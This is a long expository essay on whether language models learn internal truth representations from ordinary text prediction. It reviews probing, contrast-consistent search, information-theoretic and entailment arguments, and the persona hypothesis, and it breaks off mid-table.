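# Do Language Models Learn to Represent Truth as a Byproduct of Ordinary Training?

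## The claim and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text. The training doesn't label sentences as true or false, and it rewards the model for matching the next word even when the resulting sentence is false. Yet researchers can often use a very simple classifier to predict fairly reliably whether a sentence is true from the numbers the model computes while processing it.

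One explanation is that tracking truth helps a model predict text. If true and false sentences tend to have different continuations, a network trained to predict text might develop some internal marker of truth as a byproduct of ordinary training. This may well be right in part, but it combines several separate claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for all of them.

### What a language model computes

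A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, which the network revises over several dozen layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. In another of their examples, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sports and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

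The vector that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state, also called an activation. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

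Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a human-written text. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, and the average penalty over the text is the language-modelling loss. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.22 for that token, and one that gave it 0.1 receives 2.30. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the average. Truth can affect the loss only through its effect on what people write. If the text is a pupil's wrong answer and continues with "Rome", the model is penalised for having expected "Paris".

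A model that has had only this kind of training is called a base model. Developers usually then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further tuning on example dialogues and human ratings. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes two forms of the prediction objective. The model can predict a token from the tokens before it (next-token prediction) or fill in masked tokens using all the surrounding tokens (masked-token prediction).

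### Probes, truth directions and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict some property, without changing the model. To probe for truth, they run a few hundred or thousand statements labeled "true" or "false" through the model, save the hidden state at the end of each statement, and train the probe to predict the labels from the saved states. They use the last position because it can draw on everything before it.

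A toy case shows what the fitting does. Imagine a model whose hidden states have only two numbers, and four statements that land at these points:

| Statement | Hidden state | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Two plus two is four (true) | (2, 4) | 6 |
| Two plus two is five (false) | (0, 2) | 2 |

The sum of the two numbers separates the true statements from the false ones, because it is 6 for the true statements and 2 for the false ones. Neither number is enough alone, since the value 2 occurs in both groups. A linear probe is a weighted sum like this one with a threshold, here 4. The sum grows fastest in the direction (1, 1), which is the truth direction of this tiny model. The perpendicular direction separates geography from arithmetic and has no effect on the probe's output.

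There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression finds the weighted sum that best predicts the labels. The simpler method subtracts the average of the false points, (1, 1), from the average of the true points, (3, 3), and uses the difference. In the toy case both give the same direction, but in real models they can differ. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression gives a tilted direction whenever some other feature lies at an oblique angle to truth, so an accurate classifier may not point along the direction in which the model encodes truth.

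Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where one puts the threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly reversed. In the toy model, the sum has an AUROC of 1. Using the first number alone, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true–false pairs and ties in the other. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875.

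With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred statements, a probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so it should be judged by its score on statements that were not used to fit it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of research that probed neural networks for grammar and other properties of language, gives several reasons for caution about even that score. Probes can extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights, so a result needs a baseline. A probe may also succeed because it has the capacity to memorise, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Finally, a successful probe shows that hidden states correlate with a property, but the model may not use that property to make its predictions.

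### The claim, split into five questions

The claim goes back to Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Early in their introduction, they suggested that the usual training objectives can leave a model with internal representations "related to" truth, because truth is useful in many tasks. They worded this carefully, referring to objectives in general and not only next-token prediction, but gave no derivation. In the same passage, they warned that these objectives can also make models output falsehoods, for instance when a model learns to imitate common misconceptions. Burns and colleagues took the claim as a premise that gave them a reason to look inside models. Their experiments tested whether such a representation can be found, but did not test how it arose.

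Taken as a hypothesis in its own right, it breaks up into five questions.

- Can anyone read truth from the hidden states? This is the easiest to test, and probes are the test.
- Did the pressure to predict text put the signal there? Readability does not settle this. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers gave every training example the same value of a property, so that the property was useless for the task, and probes could still pick it up afterwards. A better argument needs a reason why a truth signal would lower the loss, such as the one that Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give: false statements cluster together in text, so spotting one helps to predict the next.
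- Is it one signal across tasks? A direction that sorts statements about cities may or may not sort sums or film reviews. Researchers check this by transfer, which means fitting a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth directions are reliable mainly where a statement calls for the recall of a fact, and break down where the model has to compute and store intermediate results.
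- Is it truth, or something that goes along with truth? In plain sentences about which country a city is in, the true ones are also the ones that a model finds probable. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the two in LLaMA-2-70B. A probe fitted only on such sentences could be reading either.
- Does the model use it? Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes sorted true from false at or near the ceiling in every one of them, yet the answers of several of the models made little or no use of that information.

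The byproduct explanation requires that a model have a truth-tracking representation and that the demands of prediction produced it. A truth-tracking representation is an internal signal that varies with whether a statement is true, across topics and wordings, and not merely with a surface cue. Whether a signal tracks truth, whether prediction produced it, and whether it affects what the model writes are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible in principle. For example, prediction could produce a signal that tracks plausibility instead of truth, or a model could have a signal that tracks truth well but has no effect on what it writes.

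The meaning of "true" also varies between studies. Marks and Tegmark apply the word only to declarative factual statements, and hold that "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Burns and colleagues mostly use questions followed by a candidate answer, so "true" means that the answer is correct. This includes correct judgments about whether a product review is positive.

### Contrast-consistent search

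An ordinary probe is trained on labels from people, so it might track what people would say rather than what is true. This is a drawback when studying what a model represents on questions where people may be wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the correct answer to a clear-cut question.

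The method starts by building contrast pairs, in which each question appears once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both versions, and the experimenter saves the two hidden states. One version is true and the other false, but the method uses no labels showing which.

The two versions also differ in a more obvious way, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the last word would give perfectly opposite verdicts on every pair without tracking which answer was correct. To prevent this, CCS normalises the two groups separately. It subtracts the average hidden state of the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions. This removes whatever all the versions in a group have in common and leaves the variation from question to question, which hopefully includes whether "Yes"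 was the right answer.

CCS then fits a linear probe that turns each normalised hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, for the probability that the statement is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The probe's weights are the ones that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss penalises a probe whose two probabilities fail to add up to one. A probe can minimise this loss trivially by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss rules that out because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe could minimise the confidence loss alone by calling every statement false, but its two probabilities would then fail to add up to one. The method therefore needs the sum of the two losses.

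| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted probe answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checking whether the result exceeds 0.5. The losses are symmetric enough that the probe sorts statements into two groups without indicating which is true. Burns and colleagues sketched a way to identify the true group using conjunctions (if two statements fall into different groups, the claim that both hold must be false). In their evaluations, however, they chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. This uses a small amount of label information and means that CCS accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

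The account of the two losses is incomplete. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested each loss alone, using a symmetric version of the confidence loss, on five datasets where the full method did well with Llama-2-7b. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone. It dropped to between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone, and did not recover when they blocked the "0.5 to everything" solution by other means. Their explanation is that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, and in contrast pairs the feature that flips within each pair is often among the largest sources of variation. So CCS works partly because it finds a prominent feature. That feature may not be truth, since *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can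 satisfy the same consistency conditions.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tried the method on six models and ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of articles, whether one text follows from another, the more plausible ending of a story, yes-no questions and physical common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the two answers, and worded the questions in about nine ways per dataset. They then took the last layer's hidden state at the last token.

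The paper compared CCS with the models' own answers, called zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved examples. Models often lean towards one answer, so the threshold was shifted until each answer came up half the time. This calibration alone raised accuracy by about five points on average. A logistic regression trained on the labels served as a ceiling. Across five of the models, CCS averaged 71.2%, the calibrated answers 67.2% and the logistic regression 83.7%. CCS also depended less on the wording of the question, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points against 6.1.

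It was surprising at the time that a method with neither labels nor access to the model's output could do this at all. But an average gain of four points over the models' own answers is modest, and most of it comes from T5, which gained 12.7 points. The other four models gained a little under two points on average, and CCS did worse than RoBERTa's own answers.

The second well-known result concerns misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a prefix of absurdly answered questions before the real one (a telescope works by means of "eye beams", the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon) to try to make the models imitate the bad answers. Most did not, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 tuned to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. According to a footnote in the paper, the models behaved much the same when the prefix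 contained correct answers, so the prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy because it was strange and not because it was false. This is a reason for caution about the natural reading, adopted by many later writers, that the model outputs falsehoods while its hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones. CCS was also less robust in UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that produces the answer, where its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%.

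Burns and colleagues took some further observations as signs of a general truth feature, including that a CCS probe trained on one dataset often worked on another. They acknowledged that the method assumes a model can judge whether an input is true and is actively doing so while it processes the text. They did not claim to know when both conditions hold.

### Which of the models had only read text

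For the byproduct explanation, the models' training histories matter more than the averages. Most of the six models had some training on labelled questions and answers, so a signal for correct answers in those models' hidden states is not very surprising, and it is weak evidence of what text prediction does on its own.

| Model | Labelled training before the test | Calibrated answers (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
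|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | textual inference (MNLI) | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | textual inference (MNLI) | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | none | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | depends on the release | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | question answering, including one test dataset | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 (not in the averages) | nine of the ten test datasets | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

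RoBERTa and DeBERTa are masked-token models and cannot easily answer questions, so Burns and colleagues first tuned both on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. They also ran CCS on the tuned versions. It is hard to think of a task that would more directly reward a network for representing whether a claim holds. It is unclear whether T5 was also trained on labelled data, because Burns and colleagues did not specify which release they used. The training data listed on Hugging Face for the original 11-billion-parameter model includes labelled versions of four of the ten test datasets (QNLI, RTE, COPA and BoolQ), whereas Google describes the later version 1.1 as trained on web text only.

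Burns and colleagues report the one test of a model trained only to fill in masked tokens. In an appendix, they ran CCS on a DeBERTa model of this kind. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the model's own output. Because the model was never trained on labels, this result counts in favour of the byproduct view. But it covers a single dataset, and judging whether "positive" describes a glowing review is a fairly special case of judging truth.

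GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, is the cleanest test of the claim among the six because it was trained only on text, by next-token prediction. It has the lowest CCS score, 61.7%, where the lowest possible score is 50%. A logistic regression probe trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 78.1%. The hidden states evidently contained some information about the right answers, but not as the prominent, self-consistent kind of feature that CCS detects. The 78.1% does not establish a truth direction either, because logistic regression is fitted to each dataset separately and can use anything that correlates with the right answer in that dataset.

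The signal in the other models did not necessarily come from their labels. RoBERTa had labelled training and scored only 62.1%. GPT-J also differs from T5 and UnifiedQA in architecture. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a later re-run of the experiments, reports that CCS gives clean results on UnifiedQA but sometimes fails on GPT models, where probes on the last layer are more sensitive to input format than probes on earlier layers. Burns and colleagues used the last layer, so their results may understate what GPT-J represents.

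The choice of tasks seems to matter at least as much. Llama-2-7b, the model in Schouten and Bloem's tests, is also a base model, and CCS accuracy on its middle layers was 99% to 100% for number comparisons, Spanish translations and the locations of cities. On the same model, accuracy was only 59% on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, and 54% on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. Both were among the ten datasets of 2022. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness on other difficult tasks. Even at the best layer, CCS accuracy was 67% on school mathematics problems and 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model that has only learned to predict text can therefore carry a signal for simple facts that a probe finds almost perfectly without labels, though CCS found very little in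 the same network for inference and everyday causal reasoning.

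## Why predicting text could reward tracking truth

A fairly simple argument supports Burns and colleagues' premise that training leaves truth-related representations behind. Writers differ in how accurate they are. An encyclopedia article that gets ten facts right will probably get the eleventh right too. A pamphlet that calls the moon landing a hoax, to take an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, is more likely than most texts to add that the Earth is flat. A model that can distinguish accurate texts from inaccurate ones will therefore predict the next claim better. It could do this by comparing the claims so far with the information it has stored about the world and carrying the result forward. If it does, its hidden states must encode that result, and a probe might find it there.

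Language models learn features for sentiment without being given sentiment labels. A reviewer's annoyance affects the wording of the rest of the review, so a model that detects it early will predict the rest better. Models might learn to represent truth for the same reason, but truth is harder to compute. Annoyance usually shows in the words themselves, whereas "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" look much alike, and a model can tell which is true only by using stored facts. Truth also helps the model predict only those later words that depend on it.

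A system trained only to predict words could still track truth, although some critics argue that it can't because it deals only in words. An insurer may care only about profit and still need accurate estimates of how often houses burn down. But such a system need not track truth, just as an insurer that can pass every claim on to someone else doesn't need accurate estimates. Whether a model tracks truth is an empirical question, and the answer presumably depends on how much doing so improves its predictions.

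### What one hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much tracking truth improves prediction for a very simple kind of text. They start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false statements near other false ones. Their simplified model makes this tendency absolute. Each text contains two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as "the capital of France" with "Paris" or "Churchill's nationality" with "British". A hidden bit shared by both statements is "true" with probability ρ, in which case both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both attributes are drawn at random from a list of A possibilities.

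Now take two models that have memorised every correct attribute and have to predict the second one. The first model ignores the hidden bit. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each of the others β = (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss on that token is

loss without the bit = −α log α − (A − 1) β log β

The second model has access to the bit. If the bit is "true", it predicts the correct attribute with certainty and pays nothing. If the bit is "false", it spreads its probability evenly over the list and pays log A. On average,

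loss with the bit = (1 − ρ) log A

As the list of possible attributes grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, a measure of how uncertain the outcome of a biased coin is. With logarithms to base 2, it comes out in bits. (One bit is about 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the penalties for "Paris" and "Rome" above.)

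Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the list is very long. On a true text, the model without the bit gives the correct attribute a probability of 0.9, and the model with the bit gives it 1, which saves 0.15 bits. On a false text, the model without the bit still puts nine tenths of its probability on the correct attribute, which almost never appears. The model with the bit gives the attribute that does appear ten times as much probability, which saves 3.32 bits. A tenth of the texts are false, so the average saving is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

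| ρ | Saving on a true text (bits) | Saving on a false text (bits) | Average saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The reward for tracking truth is greatest when true and false texts are equally common. When false texts are rare, the average reward is small and comes mostly from those texts, where the bit keeps the model from making confident wrong predictions.

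A real model cannot see the bit directly and has to infer it from the first statement. When the list of possible attributes is long, this works almost as well as seeing the bit, because a random attribute is rarely correct by chance. If ρ is 0.5 and there are 512 possible attributes, a correct first attribute makes the text 99.8% likely to be true. But the model can make this inference only if it has memorised the first fact, and the inference helps it predict the second attribute only if it has memorised the second fact too. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect a truth signal only for facts the model has memorised.

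The result also doesn't depend much on false attributes being random, which matters because real falsehoods aren't. The reduction in prediction loss equals the information that the bit carries about the next attribute. If true and false texts rarely continue with the same word, that word reveals the bit almost completely, and the reduction is close to the bit's full entropy.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the model has no other clues to whether a statement is true. Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately left out style and topic because they are correlated with truth in natural text. But a model that can judge reliability from spelling or tone has less to gain from checking facts. If ρ is 0.5 and style predicts the bit correctly 95% of the time, the most the model can gain falls from 1 bit to 0.29. (The next section deals with models that infer what kind of speaker they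 are reading.) The second assumption is that neighbouring statements always share their truth value. How closely real text fits this is an empirical question.

### How strongly falsehoods cluster

For evidence about real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used the training portion of *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024). This dataset labels 112,276 mentions of events in articles by whether each event happened, possibly happened or did not happen. They kept only the mentions with a "certain" label, which left 71,274 mentions in 2,913 articles.

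Of these mentions, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than expected by chance, a difference extremely unlikely to be a coincidence (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴⁹).

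A tiny p-value shows that an effect exists, not that it is large. What matters for the byproduct explanation is how much a model could gain, and one can estimate this from the same figures. If one mention is certain-false, the chance that another in the same article is too rises from 2.1% to 0.0009/0.0209, or 4.3%. If the first is certain-true, the chance barely moves. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

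| Pair of mentions | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both certain-false | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| First false, second true | 0.0200 | 0.0205 |
| First true, second false | 0.0200 | 0.0205 |
| Both certain-true | 0.9591 | 0.9586 |

The information that one mention gives about the other is the average, over the observed combinations, of the logarithm of each combination's observed frequency divided by the frequency expected if the mentions were independent. It comes to about 0.0003 bits. If mentions in an article always shared their label, as statements do in the simplified world, it would be 0.146 bits at this rate of falsehood, or roughly 500 times as much. The incentive is therefore faint, although evidence can build up over an article, which has about 24 such mentions on average, and a very small reward might still shape a model if it recurs across an enormous amount of text.

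A more basic problem is that the labels record whether an event happened according to the article, not whether the article is true. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge each event from the article alone. The label that became "certain-false" means that, according to the article, the event certainly did not happen, and annotators recognised it by cues such as "did not" or "prevent". In one example, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the label because it didn't happen, yet the sentence is true if the article is accurate. Conversely, if an article wrongly reports that a battle took place, the battle counts as certain-true.

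The figures show that reported non-events cluster, and there are ordinary reasons to expect this. An account of a failed rescue is bound to mention several things that nobody managed to do. The annotation rules may add to the effect, because under one of them, if an event certainly did not happen, the events that were preconditions for it get the same label.

This leaves the truth co-occurrence hypothesis without the corpus evidence that was supposed to support it, though it doesn't count against the hypothesis. A direct test would need texts in which someone had checked each assertion against the facts. The hypothesis is still plausible from everyday experience, since false statements do occur together in places like hoax sites and bad exam scripts. A large model, Llama-3-8B, also provides some indirect support. It becomes less confident in right answers when they follow false sentences,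 as one would expect if false statements occurred together in its training text.

### Pressure from the way people choose sentences

A second argument starts from what speakers try to do and doesn't involve hidden bits. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) wrote *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* in response to the view that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true in every situation where the first is.

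Their simplest case has speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that half of them believe John has one cat and half believe he has two, and that only two sentences exist, "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". A speaker of the first group can only say "at least one". A speaker of the second group says either sentence with probability ½ each time. This gives the following probabilities for texts of two sentences:

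| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| at least two | at least one | 1/8 |
| at least two | at least two | 1/8 |
| at least one | at least two | 1/8 |
| at least one | at least one | 5/8 |

According to the theorem, a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as the text "x x", because anyone who believes x also believes y. For example, speakers who have just said "at least two" are as likely to say "at least one" next as to repeat themselves, but speakers who have just said "at least one" are much less likely to say "at least two" next than to repeat themselves.

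Of course, people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought cooperative speakers do. These speakers avoid telling listeners what they already know. The example used to explain the idea is "I have two cats". "I don't have a cat" is an unlikely continuation because it contradicts the first sentence, and "I have a cat" is unlikely because it adds nothing, whereas "One is orange" is fine. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

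p(x y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y y) / p(y, then stop)

A model that predicted such text perfectly would therefore have the entailments implicit in its probabilities, and in that sense prediction rewards learning about meaning. Actual training may not get that far. Testing entailment by counting sentences is impractical. By the 2022 paper's estimate, it would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for sentences of four words, which is about the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten words. A neural network can generalise to sentences it has never seen, but the formula depends on the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. People do this so rarely that training gives a model little reason to estimate that probability well.

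Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, with natural sentences. It detected entailment clearly better than chance on all four general benchmarks, but only with its sign reversed, because entailed sentences were more probable as continuations than the theory predicted. This is probably because people repeat themselves. In six kinds of web text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them. If speakers avoided redundancy, the rate would be below 0.01%. The reversed test did better on stronger models, and its scores rose over the training of one model, Pythia-12b.

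I take two things to be at stake here for the byproduct explanation, and they pull in different directions.

Training on text evidently makes models sensitive to how the meanings of sentences relate, which supports the general idea that prediction rewards learning more than surface patterns. But a careful theory of what that reward should look like was wrong about its direction, because real writers didn't behave as assumed. The entropy derivation also rests on an assumption about writers, which nobody has checked as thoroughly.

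A model could also get every entailment right without any signal for which sentences are true. "Paris is in Japan" entails "Paris is in Asia" wherever Paris is. The speakers in the proofs only have to believe what they say, as Merrill and colleagues point out in a footnote, so their text may be full of sincere errors. This pressure rewards consistency with the text so far, even when that text is a pamphlet claiming the moon landing was a hoax.

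### What people say and what is so

The most obvious objection to this argument is that predicting text requires modeling what people will write, including their misconceptions.

One reply is that a model has to predict writers who are right as well as writers who are wrong, so it may be efficient to store one version of the facts and an estimate of how far the current writer departs from it. The model would probably also represent something like "what a person would say", but on this view there are only a few such truth-like features, and researchers could tell them apart. For example, on a question beyond human knowledge, the feature for "what a person would say" should favor neither answer, while a feature for truth might still strongly favor one.

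There may be more than a few such features. "What textbooks say" and "what supporters of this party believe" are also useful for predicting text, and a model could combine such features in many ways. The usefulness argument supports each feature to the extent that people's writing depends on it, and gives truth no special status. On questions where most writers are right, all of these features agree.

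The entropy derivation has a closely related weakness. Its simplified world defines the "true" attribute as the one that most often follows a subject in training, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. If the texts usually paired France with Rome, the same mathematics would reward a bit that recorded whether a text agreed with that pairing.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether prediction favours a true answer over an equally common false one by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every error the generator could have produced,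 then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs. The three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution, though the measure is biased downwards at small sizes. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When correct and false solutions were not equally common in the text, models preferred the more common kind. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule was in 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when it was in 80%.

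The contrast between random and consistent errors held in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution. The correct answer kept a small advantage over this rule (55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model), and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why.

The experiment used small models and artificial texts, and it measured outputs, not hidden states. But it suggests that truth's advantage is its regularity. Correct answers agree with each other and careless mistakes mostly don't, so the truth tends to be the most regular pattern in the data. A shared misconception is just as regular, though. A model trained on two consistent systems of belief would benefit from a bit recording which system the current text belongs to, but nothing in the loss would indicate which system is true.

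### Knowledge that never reaches sentences

The argument also assumes that a model applies what it has stored to the sentences it reads. It might not, because training rewards working out whether a sentence is true only if that helps predict the words that follow. A program that plays Go can judge positions extremely well without judging whether the sentence "Black is winning" is true. Similarly, a language model could learn regularities that help it predict weather reports and never use them to assess a claim about tomorrow's rain.

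The reply to this is a thought experiment about questions that no human can answer. Suppose a model can work out the answers to such questions, and it reads a long list of them, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue the list with more correct answers, since all the answers so far have been correct. To do that, it must recognize that they were correct, even though no human could have told it so. Tracking truths that humans don't know would then help the model predict text, just as tracking ordinary truths would.

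The first step seems likely, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, so it can hardly contain long runs of correct answers to questions that people can't answer. Training would therefore rarely have rewarded a model for noticing such a run, and the habit of checking whether answers are correct would have to carry over from questions that people can answer. Advocates of the idea allow for this by adding that developers may have to change how they train the model, or that it may need a suitable prompt, such as one that makes a very well-informed author seem likely. The 2022 experiments don't settle whether the habit carries over, because people knew the answers to all the questions they used.

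Even if tracking truth helps a model predict text, a linear probe might not find a truth signal inside it. The model could draw on its stored facts separately for each prediction, in some complicated way, without ever computing a single value that represents whether a statement is true. The training loss depends only on the predictions, not on how the network computes them. Explaining why true and false statements should separate along a direction in the model's activations therefore requires describing the circuit that would produce the separation, as well as the incentive to track truth.

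## Inferring truthfulness from the speaker

A model might also learn a truth signal by inferring what kind of writer produced a text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed this to explain why models seem to separate truth from falsehood without labels. They assume that no source is right about everything. A health agency may be reliable on vaccines and an atlas on capitals, and a model that learned each source's habits separately would have no general notion of reliability. But reliable sources resemble each other in ways such as tending to write formally, and they agree on many facts. A model that groups them together can infer that a writer in the group is reliable even on topics where it has never seen that writer.

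Joshi and colleagues call such a group a persona and its members agents. In their account of the training text, a persona λ determines what its agents are like, and each agent θ has beliefs and a style that determine the text x:

θ ~ p(θ | λ)

x ~ p(x | θ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". To predict the text, a model has to infer the likely persona from the words so far, and then use that persona to predict the next words.

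Suppose half of all writers belong to a truthful persona and are right 90% of the time on every topic, while the other half are right 10% of the time. A text opens with a correct claim about vaccines. The chance that its writer belongs to the truthful persona rises from 50% to 90%, so the chance that the next claim, about the moon landing, is also correct is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Now suppose instead that each writer is reliable on a random half of topics. The correct claim about vaccines then leaves the chance that the moon landing claim is correct at 50%. Under the persona hypothesis, a model can therefore form a general truth signal only if the truthful agents in its training data share features.

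"Truthful" here means consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, and "untruthful" means wrong but plausible and supported by the training text. The hypothesis does not cover errors that originate in the model.

### Questions that invite a false answer

The first evidence came from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from 2023. Joshi and colleagues gave it the questions from TruthfulQA and had another model judge whether each answer was truthful. They then trained linear probes to predict that verdict from Alpaca's hidden states as it processed the question, before it answered. The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and random guessing would score about 50% here. Probes did better at later points in the question, and were at chance on the instruction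 that preceded every question.

The probe beat chance in five of the six largest question categories, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the effect is modest. Accuracy peaked at about 70%. Alpaca answered 39% of questions truthfully on a test split, and if its overall rate was similar, always predicting "untruthful" would have been right about 61% of the time.

It is also unclear what the probe detected. The hidden states could not contain the answer's wording, because there was no answer yet. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the signal was probably the style of the question or a false presupposition in it. A question that presupposes a myth resembles the writing of people who believe the myth. Recognising this resemblance may help a model predict text, but it is quite different from judging whether a statement is true.

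*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the hidden states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after the models had read a generic trivia question but before they answered. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, and they also worked on other tests of knowledge. Trivia questions seldom have popular wrong answers, so they give little evidence that the speaker is unreliable. A simpler explanation is that the hidden states encode whether the model can answer correctly, and the Alpaca probe may have partly detected this too.

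### Tuning on true and false answers

Joshi and colleagues next tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions are mostly factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help answer a question about climate. They argued that if tuning on true answers to some questions made the model's answers to others more truthful, the tuning must be acting on something general.

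| Tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge (% truthful) | TruthfulQA, human judges (% truthful) | Other misconceptions, human judges (% truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
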